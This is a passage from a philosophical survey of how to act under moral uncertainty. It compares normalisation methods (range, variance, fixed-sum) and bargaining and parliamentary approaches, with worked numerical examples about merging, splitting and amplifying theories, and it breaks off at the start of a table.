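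The other way to make equal say precise comes from voting theory, where a voter's power is the chance that her vote is decisive if all the ways others might vote are equally likely. Suppose we know nothing about how an agent's credence is divided, and we add a tiny amount, p, to her credence in one theory. How much should this improve her decisions, as measured by that theory?

If two options differ by d in choiceworthiness on a theory, extra credence p in that theory shifts the difference in their expected choiceworthiness by about p × d. This changes the agent's choice only if the option the theory favours was behind by less than p × d, and for small p the chance of that is proportional to d. When her choice changes, the improvement on that theory is d, so the expected improvement is proportional to d². The average of d² over all pairs of options is proportional to the theory's variance,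 so theories with equal variance have equal power.

If we count only the chance of changing the agent's choice, we must equalise the average of d instead of d². Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think it more natural to include the size of the improvement, since on the utilitarian view preventing a million deaths matters much more than preventing a pinprick. The improvement has to be measured in some unit, and they use the normalised unit itself. They prove that variance normalisation is the only method that gives theories equal power by its own measure. This is a demanding test of consistency, though it would not persuade a sceptic who denies that improvements on different theories share a unit. The best case for variance normalisation is that both arguments support it in the versions Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider most natural, while each rival is supported by only one of the arguments,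 and only in a less natural version.

### Which options count

Variance also depends on how the agent lists her options, so if she uses this method to avoid worrying about how she lists her theories, she faces a similar problem. MacAskill and colleagues consider a theory that assigns 18, 16, 6 and 0 to four options and another that assigns 10, 4, 4 and 22. Both have a variance of 54. If the agent divides the last option into two that do not differ in any morally relevant way, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2, and the second theory loses influence when she normalises again.

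They solve this by giving each option a size, called a measure, with the sizes adding up to 1. If the last option has size 1/4, its two halves might have 1/8 each, and both variances stay at 54. The measure also lets them normalise many theories that have no best or worst option, for which range normalisation is undefined. Such a theory can still have a finite variance if its extreme options have small enough measure. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the measure from the agent's prior probabilities, the ones she would have before learning anything about the world. Two agents with the same moral credences may then have to act differently because they had different priors about which options they would face.

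It also matters whether the agent counts only the options in front of her (the narrow version) or those in all the decisions she might face (the broad version). MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour the narrow version because she can apply it, whereas she has little idea where an option lies among all possible ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the book, favour the broad version. On the narrow version, the decision whether to tell a lie can never matter more to Kantians than to utilitarians. When there are only two options, the narrow version also recommends whichever one the agent thinks is more likely to be better, so it produces the same cycles as My Favourite Option and, as Gustafsson showed, the same bad plan. On the broad version, a theory can give some decisions higher stakes than others, but it still can't have higher stakes overall than another theory.

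### The price

Structural methods conflict most sharply with ordinary judgements over this last restriction. MacAskill and colleagues compare two forms of utilitarianism that differ only over whose welfare counts. One counts only humans, while the other counts all sentient creatures, with each animal life worth half a human life. Suppose there are three options.

| Option | Humans only | All sentient creatures | All sentient creatures, after range normalisation |
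|---|---|---|---|
| No humans, no animals | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans, no animals | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans, 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

On the natural view, the two theories agree about humans and one of them adds something for animals. Range normalisation makes them disagree about humans, because it shrinks the 500 to 100 to match the other theory's range and so reduces the value of 100 humans to 20. Variance normalisation has much the same effect, putting the value of 100 humans at 2.12 on the humans-only view and 0.46 on the other.

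This can change what an agent should do. Suppose she has equal credence in the two theories and can save either 10 humans or 60 animals. On the natural scale, saving the humans is worth 10 on both theories. Saving the animals is worth 0 on one and 30 on the other, for an average of 15, so she should save the animals. If she keeps the exchange rate that range normalisation set in the table, saving the humans is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 and saving the animals is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3, so she should save the humans. Saving the animals comes out worse because there is more value in the world on the theory on which animals matter, and normalisation cancels out the extra value.

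A structuralist could reply that the two theories only seem to agree about humans. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that judgements like this one made it plausible that theories can be compared at all. If she dismisses them, she has less reason to prefer her position to the sceptic's.

They also describe Meursault, who begins with common-sense ethics and reads more and more nihilist literature. He decides that art and literature have no value in themselves, then that he has no reason to care about other people, and finally that his own happiness does not matter. He grows more despondent at each step, and it seems natural to say that he thinks less and less is at stake. Suppose he starts with 40 units of value in art, 40 in other people and 20 in his own happiness, and his options range from securing all of these to securing none. As he gives these values up, the range falls from 100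 to 60, then to 20, then to 0. If a structural method rescales the range to 100 as long as it is above 0, the value of his own happiness rises from 20 to 33 and then to 100, before dropping to 0 at the last step.

A structuralist might say that Meursault is despondent about how few things still matter, and that we can count those things without a common scale. His mood can be read that way, but MacAskill and colleagues require only that he is not confused if he describes himself as thinking that less and less is at stake. On a structural account, he would be confused.

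Structural methods can also conflict with a person's beliefs about how values compare. Abel is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both have value, but he is certain that if both do, the achievement from one option is worth twice as much as the pleasure from another. Range normalisation treats the two as equal when it compares the pleasure-only view with the achievement-only view. Beth believes that pleasure and achievement cannot be compared even if both have value, but a structural method will still compare the pleasure-only and achievement-only views.

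These cases count against structural accounts, but not against the claim that pure amplification only changes the notation. The humans-only view and its rival have different structures, as do Meursault's successive views, and in each case some shared content connects the views.

Leicht (2023), in *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, sees a tension between giving theories equal say and letting their stakes differ. Leicht tries to ease it by distributing the same fixed sum of choiceworthiness over the options for each theory, as in an election where each voter may spread a fixed number of votes over the candidates. The distribution can be almost even for a theory on which little is at stake. The normalised choiceworthiness of option a is CW(a) × s / (CW(a₁) + … + CW(aₙ)), where s is the fixed sum and no CW may be negative.

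Amplification still makes no difference, because k cancels out, but the zero point now matters. With s = 100, a utilitarian view that puts B at 0 and A at 30 has a gap of 100 after normalisation. If we write the same view with B at 5 and A at 35, the normalised values are 12.5 and 87.5, and the gap is 75. On the usual account, the zero point is as arbitrary as the unit. The extra sensitivity to stakes therefore comes from a number that a theory's structure does not fix.

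### A fallback for theories that cannot be compared

MacAskill and colleagues recommend variance normalisation only for theories that cannot be compared, where by assumption there are no real stakes to misrepresent. They do not claim that it shows how much is really at stake on each theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are more neutral. They allow that someone might use such methods even for theories that can be compared, to prevent theories with extreme stakes from dominating, much as a society might limit the influence of a person with extraordinarily strong preferences. They report disagreeing among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories actually compare.

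MacAskill and colleagues suggest a procedure that, like Tarsney's coarse-grained form of My Favourite Theory, starts with comparability classes. The agent works out expected choiceworthiness within each class. She then normalises the classes by variance and adds them up, weighting each by its total credence, whereas on Tarsney's view she follows the class with the most credence. An amplified theory can still outweigh the other members of its class, but amplifying every theory in a class by the same factor changes nothing.

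The agent must therefore decide whether her theories are comparable before she can apply the procedure, and her answer may change what she should do. Suppose in the running case she has 30% credence in the utilitarian view and 70% in the rights view. If the views are comparable and the gaps of 30 and 10 are real, A wins by 9 to 7, so she should kill one person to save several. If they are not comparable, the two gaps become equal and B wins by 70 to 30, so she should refrain.

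## Letting theories bargain instead of adding their values

An agent can avoid deciding whether her theories are comparable if she never adds their values together. She could instead imagine representatives of each theory negotiating over what she will do, with each representative's influence depending on her credence in the theory. Since people strike bargains without first agreeing on how to compare their satisfactions, she may not need a common scale for her theories.

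### Multiplying gains

The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. Each party measures its gain from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply a version that uses credences as exponents. With d for the disagreement point, the agent should choose the option a that maximises

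[CW₁(a) − CW₁(d)]^p₁ × [CW₂(a) − CW₂(d)]^p₂ × … × [CWₙ(a) − CWₙ(d)]^pₙ

Her options include lotteries between acts, and she may not choose anything that a theory ranks below the disagreement point.

In the running case, suppose the disagreement point is as bad as the worst available option on each theory, so that both theories put it at 0. If the agent kills with probability q, the gain is 10(1 − q) on the rights view and 30q on the utilitarian view. She should maximise

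[10(1 − q)]^0.8 × [30q]^0.2

which is highest at q = 0.2. She should therefore let a random device decide, with a 20% chance of killing. When there are only two options and the disagreement point is of this kind, each theory's preferred option always gets a chance equal to the agent's credence in that theory.

The rule is more attractive when a compromise is available. Suppose a third option is 70% of the way from the worst option to the best on both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the agent should choose it outright if her credence in each theory is between 30% and 70%. With the running case's credences of 80% and 20%, the product is highest if she takes the compromise with probability 2/3 and refrains with probability 1/3, so she never kills.

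Amplification has no effect. If we multiply the utilitarian numbers by k, the second factor becomes [30kq]^0.2 = k^0.2 × [30q]^0.2, and k^0.2 is the same whatever q is. If the agent moves only half of her utilitarian credence to a version with k = 4, the utilitarian part of the product is

[30q]^0.1 × [120q]^0.1 = 4^0.1 × [30q]^0.2

and the best q is still 0.2. Exact duplicates make no difference either, because [30q]^0.1 × [30q]^0.1 = [30q]^0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence and contrast it with My Favourite Theory, where the same split can change the verdict.

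The rule favours compromise because maximising the product amounts to maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains. A logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the rule avoids leaving any theory with very little. But the gains are themselves averages over chance outcomes. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe James, who is torn between giving to a poverty charity and an animal charity. If each theory's values rise in proportion to the money spent, splitting his budget is optimal under the rule, but so is staking the whole budget on a suitably weighted coin. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2023) also finds that the Nash solution violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that randomising is never strictly better than every act it randomises over.

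### Why credences have to be the weights

Nash's original solution has no exponents, so duplicates can greatly change the outcome. Suppose two representatives divide a resource that each values in proportion to the share it receives. If one side gets x, the product is x(1 − x), which is highest at x = 1/2. If we list that side's theory twice, the product becomes x × x × (1 − x), which is highest at x = 2/3. With n listings, that side's share is n/(n + 1), so splitting a theory can give it almost the whole resource.

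Economists call the reverse of this effect the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse by bargaining as a member of a group than alone. If three people divide a resource by Nash's rule, each gets 1/3. If two of them form a union that bargains as one party and splits its share equally, the union gets 1/2 and each member gets 1/4. Chae and Heidhues show that forming a coalition can benefit its members in other settings, but not in pure bargaining, where nobody gains anything unless everyone agrees. They attribute this to the members giving up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one.

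Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, restores those rights by making a coalition's chance of having its proposal put to the others proportional to its size. In his example, three players share about 5.19. When every coalition has the same chance, joining forces lowers two players' expected payoffs from 1.135 to 1.125 each. When the chance is proportional to size, joining forces raises them to 1.167. Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, derive a family of solutions in which the bargaining power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, where α is a constant of at least 0. A group has one voice in total if α is 0, and one voice per member if α is 1.

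We can use the same formula to see which weights protect an agent against duplicates. Suppose a theory with credence p has weight p^α. If she divides it into two equal entries, their combined weight is

2 × (p/2)^α = 2^(1 − α) × p^α

which equals the original weight only if α is 1. Under a scheme that gives each theory votes in proportion to the square root of its credence, α is 1/2 and the split adds 41% to the theory's weight. A bargaining rule is therefore safe from duplicates if influence belongs to credence, which the entries share, and not to the entries themselves.

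### If the representatives cannot agree

In a real negotiation, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that there is no such fact about imaginary representatives, so the agent has to choose a disagreement point. They consider the worst available result on each theory, a lottery in which each theory's chance of dictating the choice equals the agent's credence in it, and some fixed alternative such as doing nothing.

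The choice can affect what she should do. In one of their examples, Abdullah is unsure whether only humans matter and has four grant applications.

| Grant | All sentient creatures matter | Only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

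Suppose Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories and measures gains from the worst result on each. Without the rat application, the worst results are 10 and 0, and he should fund the eradication project, which has gains of 5 and 9. With it, the worst results are −50 and 0. The cash transfers then have gains of 60 and 10, a product of 600, and the eradication project has gains of 65 and 9, a product of 585. He should now fund the cash transfers, even though the only change is an added application that nobody would fund. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that he could prevent this by ignoring any option that is worse than some alternative on at least one theory and better on none.

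The disagreement point also determines how far the rule avoids swamping, which they call fanaticism. In general, a theory does badly in the negotiation if failure would be terrible on it and only slightly bad on its rival. Suppose that in the running case, failure is worth −90 on the rights view and −3 on the utilitarian view. By their formula, the agent should kill for certain if the ratio of her utilitarian credence to her rights credence exceeds

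(10 / 90) × (33 / 30) ≈ 0.12

so a utilitarian credence of 11% is enough. Amplifying the utilitarian view would not lower this threshold, since each fraction compares values within one theory. But anyone who could choose the disagreement point could lower it.

### A parliament of delegates

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops an idea that Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The agent imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates can trade votes, propose new options and agree on compromises before each casts one vote. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning will equal its share of the vote, a method called proportional chances voting. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. But the agent actually takes the option with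 the most votes, so she never takes one that almost every delegate opposed.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner. Of her 100 delegates, 40 represent a utilitarianism that counts only humans, and they want the pork pie she would most enjoy. Another 30 count pigs but not clams and want linguine with clams, 10 count clams too and want lentil curry, and 20 object only to pork. If the delegates did not negotiate, the linguine could win with up to 50 votes. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

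Newberry and Ord argue that individuation is not a problem because delegates vote as individuals, so it makes no difference whether 90 delegates represent utilitarianism or 9 represent each of ten varieties that agree about the choice. This is clearly true of the vote, but whether it is true of the negotiation depends on how the delegates negotiate, which they do not specify. If each party sent one negotiator and all negotiators had equal power, splitting one large party into ten small ones would give it ten negotiators instead of one, and the joint-bargaining paradox would return.

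In the running case, the delegates have nothing to trade, so the 80 for the rights view outvote the other 20 and the agent refrains. The parliament then works just like My Favourite Option, and Newberry and Ord accept that it can produce the same cycles.

### Giving each theory a share of the resources

In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd uses a market as his model. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's money and time equal to the agent's credence in that theory, and who can spend or trade it. A donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations should therefore divide her donations 60 to 40. If the decision cannot be divided, each representative instead gets that share of the tickets in a lottery for the right to decide.

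The representatives can also make contracts. Suppose a donor has 100 units to spend and equal credence in two theories. The first values a unit spent on X, Y and Z at 10, 9 and −10, and the second at −10, 9 and 10. Acting alone, one representative would spend 50 units on X and the other would spend 50 on Z, for a total value of 0 on each theory. If they agree to spend everything on Y, the total is 900 on each.

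When several contracts would benefit everyone, Lloyd tentatively uses a rule he calls Position Maximin. The rule first discards every outcome that some representative thinks is worse than disagreement, or that could be improved for one representative without harming another. For each representative, it then scores each remaining outcome by the fraction of remaining outcomes, including itself, that it is at least as good as. The rule selects the outcome whose lowest score is highest. For example, if three representatives rank three outcomes from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z, the lowest score is 1/3 for X and for Z but 2/3 for Y, so they choose Y. Since the scores use only rankings, amplification cannot change them, and a duplicate representative only repeats an existing score.

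Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, keep the property rights but divide the gains from trade by Nash's unweighted product. They call the difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's weighted version unimportant for their purposes, but without the weights, splitting a theory into duplicates can again affect the bargain. In their main example, Jane divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that she gives to fertility, contraception and malaria charities, her donations are worth 10f − 10c + 3m on the first view and −10f + 10c + 3m on the second. Without a bargain, the theories' representatives would fund fertility and contraception equally and achieve nothing on either view, so they agree to give everything to the malaria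 charity.

If total utilitarianism is listed twice, at 25% each, the disagreement point is unchanged, but the product includes the utilitarian gain twice and is highest when about 1% of the money goes to the fertility charity. With ten listings at 5% each, that share rises to about 17%. It can't exceed 23%, because beyond that the anti-natalist representative would do better to refuse the contract. Raising each gain to the power of the theory's credence would remove this effect.

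The authors also disagree about the lottery for indivisible choices. One author finds it plausible that someone with 10% credence in a theory should have a 10% chance of pushing a man in front of a trolley if the theory requires it, while another finds this wildly unattractive. They therefore offer an alternative in which the agent takes the option with the greatest chance of winning.

### One decision or many

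All these approaches have trouble with how to divide up decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and commonsense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help the homeless.

| Jenny's choices | Total utilitarianism | Commonsense morality |
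|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats this as one decision, the weighted Nash solution is to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. If she treats it as two separate decisions, the solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. Expected choiceworthiness with a fixed common scale gives the same recommendation either way when the two issues are independent.

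Newberry and Ord argue that bundling all of life's decisions together would solve the problem, but that nobody could work out the answer. Lloyd lets the theories' representatives make contracts about future choices, which the agent revises to what they would have been if she had always had her current credences. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that an agent's options are the plans she can now decide on. Jenny can decide on both matters at once, so she should treat them as one decision. This proposal is sensible, but it makes the right choice depend on how far ahead someone can plan.

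Partly because of this difficulty, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded in 2019 that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than expected choiceworthiness with structural normalisation.

### Higher stakes without more influence

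Jenny's case shows that bargaining can be somewhat sensitive to stakes. Each representative gives way on the issue that matters less according to its theory and prevails on the one that matters more. But a theory gains no extra influence when it implies that more is at stake overall, which is also true of normalisation methods that give every theory equal say.

Lloyd puts the objection in terms of amplification. Suppose an agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and moves her credence in the second to an amplified version of it with k = 100. On the property rights approach, nothing changes, even if she really has come to believe that a hundred times as much is at stake.

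Lloyd prefers to reply that no such belief is possible, because we can compare differences in choiceworthiness only within a theory. When people say that killing animals is much worse if animals have rights, he takes them to mean that its wrongness is a larger multiple of some benchmark, such as the wrongness of killing a human. He also does not accept that a utilitarianism that counts only humans agrees about humans with one that also counts animals, since only the second would ever sacrifice human welfare for animals. He cites Hedden's example of total and average utilitarianism as a clear case of incomparability. Lloyd concludes that the simplest hypothesis is that theories are never comparable, though he admits that he has no conclusive argument against amplified theories.

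The benchmark reading works well for animal rights, but it does not help with Sophie's choice between Benthamite and kinship utilitarianism. The ratios to every benchmark are the same on both views, so Lloyd would have to say she is wrong to think more is at stake on one of them. The case of total and average utilitarianism shows at most that some theories are incomparable, which MacAskill and colleagues already accept.

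Kaczmarek and colleagues present the same insensitivity as an advantage. They imagine a donor who can save a child's life or support a religious charity that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. She has almost no faith in the religion, but its stakes are so high that maximizing expected choiceworthiness may require her to fund the charity anyway. Under their approach, the religion's representative controls only a tiny share of her money, however much a soul is worth. Lloyd mentions that one could try to make the property rights approach sensitive to comparisons between theories. But if higher stakes gave a theory a larger share, most of the donor's money could again go to the religious charity.

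## Which rules survive splitting, merging and amplification

Bargaining and normalisation give the same verdicts when a theory is amplified, while expected choiceworthiness on a common scale gives the same verdicts when theories are merged. An agent who worries about how she lists her theories would like a rule whose verdicts don't change under amplification, merging or exact duplication.

Splitting a theory into identical copies does not change the result under any rule that scores each option on each theory separately, weights the scores by credence and adds them up. These rules include expected choiceworthiness, range and variance normalisation, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule.

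Hänni and Popper (2023) use Harsanyi's theorem about social welfare to argue that any rational procedure for a single decision gives the same choice as maximising some weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness functions. This is a reason to concentrate on sums. But the result does not determine the weights, and merging and amplification cause problems by changing them.

### Merging partly opposed versions

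The following example and the correlation formula after it are new here, not drawn from the literature. An agent is torn between two equally likely versions of a view, and also has some credence in a rival. Every theory in the table has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so variance normalisation leaves its numbers alone. (1.41 is the square root of 2.)

| Option | Version 1 | Version 2 | Rival | Average of the versions | Average, normalised |
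|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | −1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| b | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −1 | −1 | 1.41 | −1 | −1.41 |

Suppose she has 55% credence in the view, divided equally between its versions, and 45% in the rival. If she lists the versions separately, the total for a is

0.275 × 1 + 0.275 × 1 − 0.45 × 1.41 = −0.09

Options b and c total 0, and d totals 0.09. She should choose d, which is tied for worst on both versions of the view she thinks is more likely than not to be true.

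If she merges the versions before normalising, their average is (1, 0, 0, −1). Its variance is only 0.5, so normalising stretches it to (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41). Option a now totals 0.55 × 1.41 − 0.45 × 1.41 = 0.14, and she should choose a. The merged view outweighs the rival once its credence exceeds 50%. If the versions are listed separately, their combined credence p must satisfy p > (1 − p) × 1.41, so it must exceed 58.6%.

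The two versions agree about a and d but are opposed about b and c, which account for half of each version's variance. When the agent averages the versions, their disagreements cancel, leaving a gap of 2 between a and d. The rival has the same variance as each version, but all of it comes from a and d, so its gap between them is 2.83. Averaging partly opposed theories therefore shrinks their spread. Normalising the average restores the spread, all of which then comes from a and d.

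We can calculate the size of this effect for any two equally credible versions. Let r be the correlation between them, which is the average product of their normalised scores. The variance of their average is

(1 + 1 + 2r) / 4 = (1 + r) / 2

Normalising divides by the square root of this figure. If the agent lists a view as two versions, the view therefore keeps √((1 + r) / 2) of the influence it would have had if she had merged them first. In the example, r is 0, so the view keeps 71%.

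| Correlation r | Influence the split view keeps | Credence needed to beat a rival exactly opposed to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 53.6% |
| 0 | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 66.7% |

With n equally credible versions, each pair correlated by r, the share becomes √((1 + (n − 1) × r) / n). A hundred uncorrelated versions would keep only 10%. But if r is positive, the share never falls below √r, however many versions there are. Tracy's 98% credence in prioritarianism is spread over 98 versions. If each pair has a correlation of 0.9, separate variance normalisation leaves them with 95% of their influence, which is still far more than utilitarianism has with 2% credence.

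It is not obvious that we should restore the spread of the view in the four-option example, since two voters who partly disagree don't get extra votes to make up for it. But the agent has one view with an unsettled detail, and it seems wrong for her doubts about b and c to weaken her fairly confident belief that a is better than d.

The correlation can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* describes ten theories on which nine options are reasonable and the tenth is terrible. On five of the theories, the tenth option falls short of the best by about 10 times as much as the second-worst option does. On the other five, it falls short by about 10 billion times as much. Variance normalisation gives the second five almost no influence on the choice among the nine reasonable options. If an agent split a single view in this way, half of it would lose most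 of its influence because the two halves disagree about how bad the tenth option is, even though she would never choose it.

### Range normalisation and fixed benchmarks

Under range normalisation, option a beats d by 0.55 to 0.45 in the four-option example, whether or not the agent merges the two versions. Option a is joint best and d is joint worst on both versions, so when each version is scaled from 0 to 1, the average of the two still runs from 0 to 1.

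Range normalisation fails when the versions of a view do not share a best and a worst option. In another example constructed here, two versions of a view score three options at (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with 30% credence each. A rival with 40% credence scores them at (0, 0, 1). If the agent normalises each theory separately, the totals are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so she should choose the third option. If she merges the two versions first, their average is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which range normalisation stretches to (1, 1, 0). The totals become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so she should choose either of the first two options. Two similar candidates can lose an election in the same way, by dividing their supporters' votes.

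Averaging the versions preserves their range only if one option is best on every version and another is worst on every version. Otherwise, the average has a smaller range, and normalising magnifies it. Variance normalisation gives the same verdicts in this example, because the two versions have a correlation of −0.5 and keep half their influence.

Range normalisation gives the same result whether versions of a theory are merged or kept separate if they share a best option, a worst option and a range. Sharing only the best and worst options is not always enough. If one version has a range of 10 on the common scale and another has a range of 1, merging them on that scale gives the first far more weight per point of credence, while normalising them separately gives them equal weight.

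The post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, which draws on joint work with Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill, rates range normalisation highest among five methods for its formal properties. Unlike variance normalisation, range normalisation gives the same result when an agent adds a copy of an existing policy or distinguishes two situations whose differences are irrelevant to every theory. The post nonetheless leans towards max-mean, which compares the best policy with a random one. Max-mean requires less agreement between versions of a theory for merging them not to affect the result. If the versions start with the same gap between the best and the mean, they need only share a best option.

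A commenter on the post suggests scaling every theory so that a dollar has the same value on each. This would solve the problem of shrinking spread, because if a dollar is worth 1 on every version of a view, it is also worth 1 on their average, so the average needs no rescaling. One worry in the discussion is that the rule could give pathological answers for theories on which money hardly matters. If a dollar is worth almost nothing on a theory, scaling it up to 1 multiplies every other value on that theory by an enormous factor, and if a dollar is worth nothing, the rule is undefined. A broader benchmark, such as a small share of everything the agent owns, would make such cases rarer.

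### Why no rule can ignore both merging and amplification

The versions in the four-option example had already been normalised, so the only problem was that averaging shrank their spread. Merging on a common scale creates a further problem that no choice of benchmark can solve. The proof below was worked out for this report and needs only the arithmetic in the running case.

Merging the rights view (80%) with the utilitarian view (20%) gives a single theory that favours refraining (B) over killing (A) by 8 − 6 = 2. If the agent first amplifies the utilitarian view with k = 2, the merged theory favours A by 12 − 8 = 4. In each case the merged theory has all her credence and rescaling it cannot reverse its ranking, so she should choose B without the amplification and A with it.

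Now suppose she doesn't merge the theories and uses an additive rule that rescales each one separately and ignores k. The rule's verdict is the same with and without the amplification, so it can't match the merged theory's verdict in both cases. Range normalisation, for example, favours B by 0.8 to 0.2 either way, so merging changes its verdict when k is 2.

Nothing depends on these particular numbers. Suppose a theory with credence p favours x over y by u, and another with credence 1 − p favours y over x by v. After the agent amplifies the first theory by k, the merged theory favours x if

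p × k × u > (1 − p) × v

and favours y if the inequality runs the other way. A large enough k makes x win. If x wins already, amplifying the second theory will make y win instead. The verdict on the merged theory therefore changes with the amplification, whereas a rule that ignores amplification gives the separate theories the same verdict throughout. Merging must make a difference at some level of amplification.

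The proof shows that no rule, additive or not, can meet all three of these conditions: its verdicts do not depend on k, merging makes no difference, and an agent who is certain of a theory follows it. The verdicts of My Favourite Theory and credence-weighted Nash bargaining do not depend on k, so merging can change them. In the running case, the bargaining rule gives killing a 20% chance with or without the amplification, but after merging, the agent either certainly refrains or certainly kills. The proof also covers what *Intertheoretic utility comparison* calls collective normalisation, in which a theory's scale may depend on the agent's other theories and her credences in them.

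Someone who thinks theories have no common unit can object that the merger never made sense. The technical appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* counts two sets of numbers as the same theory if one is a positive multiple of the other, so the "average" of two theories depends on which multiples the agent happened to write down. The objection is fair, but it avoids the trade-off by forbidding mergers, and an agent may have merged theories without noticing. For example, the "utilitarianism" on her list may already be a rough average of several versions she never distinguished.

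### Listing only the finest versions

She could try to undo such mergers by splitting every view as finely as possible and normalising each version before doing any averaging. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues set up their framework in roughly this way. They consider an agent with credence only in complete theories, which assign a value to every possible option in every possible situation. To find an option's choiceworthiness on a narrower claim, such as "eating meat is permissible", the agent must average over the complete theories on which the claim is true. They therefore call comparisons between complete theories the bedrock question, though they admit that real people mostly have credence in narrower claims.

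This policy always gives the agent a definite list. Amplification also causes no problem, because an amplified version is a duplicate after normalisation. But in the four-option example she has to choose d, since the finest list contains the two versions and not their average. She can defend this choice only by arguing that it was a mistake to treat the two versions as one view.

The policy also penalises views with many unsettled details. Suppose an agent has equal credence in classical utilitarianism, which is fully specified, and in commonsense morality, which is spread over a great many versions with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Commonsense morality keeps about 71% of its influence, so it loses to utilitarianism where the two are directly opposed. My Favourite Theory would penalise it more heavily. To work out the size of the policy's penalty, the agent would need to know the correlations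 between theories she has never spelled out.

The agent must also know where to stop splitting. Tarsney considers normalising "hedonistic utilitarianism is true and it will rain tomorrow" separately from "hedonistic utilitarianism is true and it won't". The moral significance of a unit of pleasure would then generally depend on the weather. To avoid this absurdity, she should split her moral theories but not the factual hypotheses that go with them.

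That makes the boundary between moral and factual uncertainty important. If the person who doubts that chickens are persons is unsure what personhood requires, she has two moral theories and should normalise each one. If she is unsure what chickens are like, she has one theory and should average over the facts before normalising. Her verdict may differ between the two cases, although the main argument for expected choiceworthiness was that she should not have to find out which kind of doubt she has.

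In his 2017 dissertation, Tarsney rejects the demand that we either use rules whose answers don't depend on how finely we divide theories or always use the finest divisions. First, he argues that grouping theories need not be arbitrary, since some share structure that others lack. Second, some theories may only sort options into permissible and impermissible. He thinks the only rule available for these is My Favourite Option, which gives different answers depending on how finely theories are divided.

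Tarsney illustrates the difference with Betty, who can save five people by destroying a runaway truck, but this would also kill the innocent driver and destroy the priceless art on board.

| Betty's theories | Credence | Kill the driver | Don't kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain matter | 30% | −30 | −100 |
| Pleasure, pain and art matter | 30% | −230 | −100 |
| Killing innocent threats is permissible | 25% | Permissible | Impermissible |
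| Killing innocent threats is impermissible | 15% | Impermissible | Permissible |

If she applies My Favourite Option to all four theories, she should kill, because killing is 55% likely to be permissible and not killing is 45% likely. But the first two theories share a unit, the value of pleasure, so she can average them before checking what each theory permits. On Tarsney's figures, killing then has an expected value of 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−230) = −78, and not killing has −60. The merged theory therefore forbids killing, and she has 60% credence in it, so killing is only 25% likely to be permissible.

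Merging can therefore change the verdict of My Favourite Option. Tarsney prefers the merged verdict because Betty knows that more is at stake on the theory that values art, and the finer list leaves this information out. His argument is persuasive as long as the shared unit is secure. If it isn't, Betty's verdict depends on a number that nobody can justify. If destroying the art counted as −150 units instead of −200, killing would come to −63 and still lose, but at −130 units it would come to −57 and win.

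### Comparable and incomparable theories together

Betty's procedure, which merges the theories she can compare and uses a cruder rule for the rest, is a simple form of what MacAskill and colleagues call a multi-step procedure. In the full procedure, the agent first merges the theories in each comparability class and then normalises the classes by variance, as described earlier. Last, she uses the Borda rule to add any ordinal theories, which rank options but do not measure the gaps between them. MacAskill defended a similar account in 2010. The book presents the multi-step procedure as a natural approach but rejects it because of the following case.

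| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
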